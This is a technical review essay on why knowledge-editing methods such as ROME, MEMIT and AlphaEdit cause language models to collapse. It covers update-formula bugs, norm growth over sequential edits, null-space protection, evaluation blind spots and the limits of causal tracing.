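In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit could leave a model unable to write coherent text. They edited fresh copies of three models using CounterFact, a set of about 21,900 deliberately false statements. Inserting a single statement caused a collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to over 184,000, and accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

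The change to the weights was itself enormous, although the title suggests a tiny cause with an enormous effect. In a second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) traced the change to an inconsistency in ROME's code. The code used the averaged key in some places and the key of the name without any preceding text in others, so the denominator in the update formula used two different keys. In GPT-2 XL, this denominator averaged 0.04 in the cases that collapsed, compared with 9.6 in normal cases.

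In the two-dimensional example, the correct denominator is 1.11. If the bare key were (9, −0.99) instead of (1, 1), the denominator would be 0.01, and the division alone would make the update 111 times as large. This kind of mismatch occurred mostly when the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens.

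Using the averaged key everywhere stopped the collapses. In the problem cases for GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently found the same fault. The editing formula was sensitive here because it divided by a number near zero, which magnifies any error in that number, so the collapses aren't evidence that the network itself is sensitive.

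In GPT-2 XL, the corrected method changed the answer for only 5% of the facts that had caused collapses, because the test prompts still began with the bare name. Putting random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100%, but only 17% of the edits carried over to paraphrases.

### Why repeated edits add up

Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-J still worked after 5,000 consecutive edits with the corrected code, though its performance gradually declined. The new answer remained more probable than the old one for 98% of the edited facts, compared with 62% under the original code.

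Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, proposed an explanation based on sensitivity. They proved an upper limit on how much a key would have to change for the edited matrix to return the old value. This limit rises with the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In Llama 2 7B, the condition number of the edited matrix rose rapidly as edits accumulated, and general abilities declined at the same time.

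A high condition number doesn't by itself mean that a layer has become fragile. The model only multiplies keys by the matrix and never has to recover a key from a value, so the smallest singular value hardly affects the result. For example, the matrices [[10, 0], [0, 0.1]] and [[10, 0], [0, 0.001]] have condition numbers of 100 and 10,000, yet their outputs for a key of length one differ by less than 0.1.

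Ma and colleagues' measurements support a simpler explanation. The condition number rose because the largest singular value grew, while the smallest barely changed. They also measured the sum of the updates made with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers. Its largest singular value was 7 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. Each edit was small compared with the original matrix, but the total was not. Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks any singular value of the total that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 7B with PRUNE performed nearly as well as before editing, while without it performance was close to zero.

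### A feedback loop in the editor

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the total grows so fast. If we ignore C, one edit changes the squared size of the matrix by a simple amount:

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_(n−1)‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the two-dimensional example, the squared lengths of v_new, v_old and the key are 10, 2 and 2, so the edit adds (10 − 2)/2 = 4 to the matrix's squared size, raising it from 2 to 6. The loop arises because the editor searches for each new value using a model that earlier edits have changed. A larger matrix leads to longer new values, which enlarge the matrix further. If each edit added 0.1% to the squared size on average, the matrix would be 12 times as large after 5,000 edits.

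This growth is exponential over successive edits, not over layers or tokens. Like the doubling rule x → 2x, it isn't chaotic. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports such growth in Llama 3 8B. It found that the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and that no single edit made them smaller.

Liu and colleagues broke the loop by rescaling every new value to a standard length measured in the unedited model. In Llama 3 8B, this delayed the collapse under MEMIT from about 400 edits to 1,500. Rescaling didn't weaken the edits, since when they edited 1,000 facts separately, each in a fresh copy of the model, the share that succeeded was at least as high with rescaling as without.

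This comparison is the best evidence on what causes the collapse. The rescaling limits only the size of the editor's changes and leaves the later layers as they were. If those layers had turned small errors into collapse, the limit should have helped much less. Sensitivity may still contribute near the end of a long sequence of edits. After 500 MEMIT edits, the edited layer's activations on unrelated prompts had moved far from their usual range, so later layers received inputs unlike those they had learned to handle, although the changes were no longer small by then.

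### Protecting what the model already knows

Another approach is to choose edits that leave known facts alone. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the null space, the set of directions in which these keys have almost no component. It then removes every part of an update that acts outside the null space.

If all the keys to protect lay along (1, 0) in the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix would be [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. It would still map (1, 1) to (1, 3) and would leave the output for (1, 0) exactly unchanged. However, the output for a slightly different key, (1, 0.05), would shift by 0.1.

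Such leaks occur in practice because the null space is only approximate. Fang and colleagues treat directions as empty if their eigenvalue is below 0.01, and the sample can't include everything a model knows. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work showing that the leak accumulates over successive edits.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tested how long the protection lasts. Each cell below gives efficacy first, then specificity. Efficacy is the percentage of edited facts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. Specificity is the percentage of similar but unedited facts for which it still assigns a higher probability to the true answer. A model that favored neither answer would score about 50% on both.

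| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

GPT-J's low result at 5,000 edits may be a measurement fault, because a model that had really collapsed would be unlikely to recover after 5,000 more edits, and its scores on general tasks declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan leave this open. The collapse of Llama 3 8B has independent support, since Liu and colleagues also saw AlphaEdit fail on that model after about 4,000 edits. When they added their rescaling, the model did not collapse within the nearly 21,000 edits they made. So AlphaEdit, though designed to protect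 known facts, was failing largely because its values grew.

AlphaEdit also fails on some models for a different reason. After 2,000 edits, its efficacy was 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% in Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the method doesn't fit Gemma 2's architecture, which normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The editing formula assumes that a change in the output reaches the stream unaltered.

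### Side effects that standard tests miss

Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones stayed stable until about 5,000 edits, then worsened sharply, although none of the edits concerned safety. These losses came late in the series, which again suggests that the damage accumulates over many edits.

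Tests that check only a few unrelated facts can miss the collapse of a model. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 but received a perfect score for leaving other facts unchanged. Another edit received the lowest possible score, although the model still worked normally. They recommend monitoring perplexity, which closely tracked performance on other tasks.

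Edits damage a model's recall of similar facts much earlier than its general abilities. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 8B rated the true answer more likely for only 69% of the similar facts, down from 89%, while its accuracy on unrelated questions from another dataset hardly changed. The specificity test is deliberately hard. If an edit moves Paris out of France, for instance, the test checks which country the model places Marseille in. Similar subjects tend to have similar keys, so f(k) is probably well above zero for them. This spillover doesn't require amplification either.

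### Related facts that should change

When an edit changes one fact, the facts that depend on it should change too. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and no longer in the same city as Seattle's Pike Place Market. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and edits often fail to produce them. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so the reverse statement, from the city to the landmark, needs its own edit.

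Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of concepts in Llama 2 7B, then checked whether the model reclassified each concept's examples to match. It mostly kept the old classifications, scoring 25 on reclassification after 20 edits and 10 after 100. This was partly because only about half of the edits to the definitions succeeded. Audio-language models showed a similar weakness in *SAKE* (2025), where most editing methods did worse than a random baseline on related knowledge after several edits in a row.

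The formula suggests why. An edit affects another question only if that question produces a similar key at the edited layer. Marseille's key may resemble that of Paris, even though moving one city should not move the other. A question about landmarks in Paris may never produce the Space Needle's key, although its answer should change. An edit therefore spreads to questions with similar keys, which aren't necessarily the ones whose answers should logically change. Making f(k) smaller for other keys would reduce the spillover but wouldn't update the answers that the edit missed.

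### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

ROME edits a layer chosen by a method called causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Layers where this recovers much of the probability seem to store the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several different layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success,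 and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

The choice of layer matters less than a reader might infer from the first of these percentages. Average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer. An engineer can overwrite an answer in almost any layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute.

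If a model stores a fact in several places, the old fact may survive an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that carefully worded prompts can make edited models return to the original answer. Attention in later layers brings information about the old fact back to the last token. This resembles self-repair, but the simplest explanation is that the edit changed only one of the places that held the fact. Of the failures described here, this one fits distributed storage best.

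### Do gains predict which edits go wrong?

No study appears to have tested whether Lyapunov exponents, or the Jacobians of later layers, predict which edits succeed or cause damage. The closest work is on the edited matrices themselves. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made random changes of equal size to MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B, each affecting a different group of singular directions. Changes to the directions with the largest singular values sharply lowered scores on general tasks, while changes to those with the smallest had little effect.

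Edits gradually damage the same sensitive directions. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the leading directions rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the original ones, and the model collapsed. When Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of each update that affected these directions, MEMIT had 83% efficacy after 10,000 edits on a question-answering dataset where it otherwise degraded quickly.

These results show that the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. Two changes of equal size can shift the layer's output by very different amounts, depending on how strongly the keys from real inputs point along the directions the changes affect. The damaging changes may simply have caused larger shifts in the residual stream, so the results don't show that later layers amplify those shifts.

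Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by measuring an edit's leak on unrelated prompts and multiplying it by the Jacobians of the later layers. If this product predicted the damage much better than the size of the leak alone, amplification would be part of the cause. The test would work best for single edits, whose leaks are small enough for a linear approximation.
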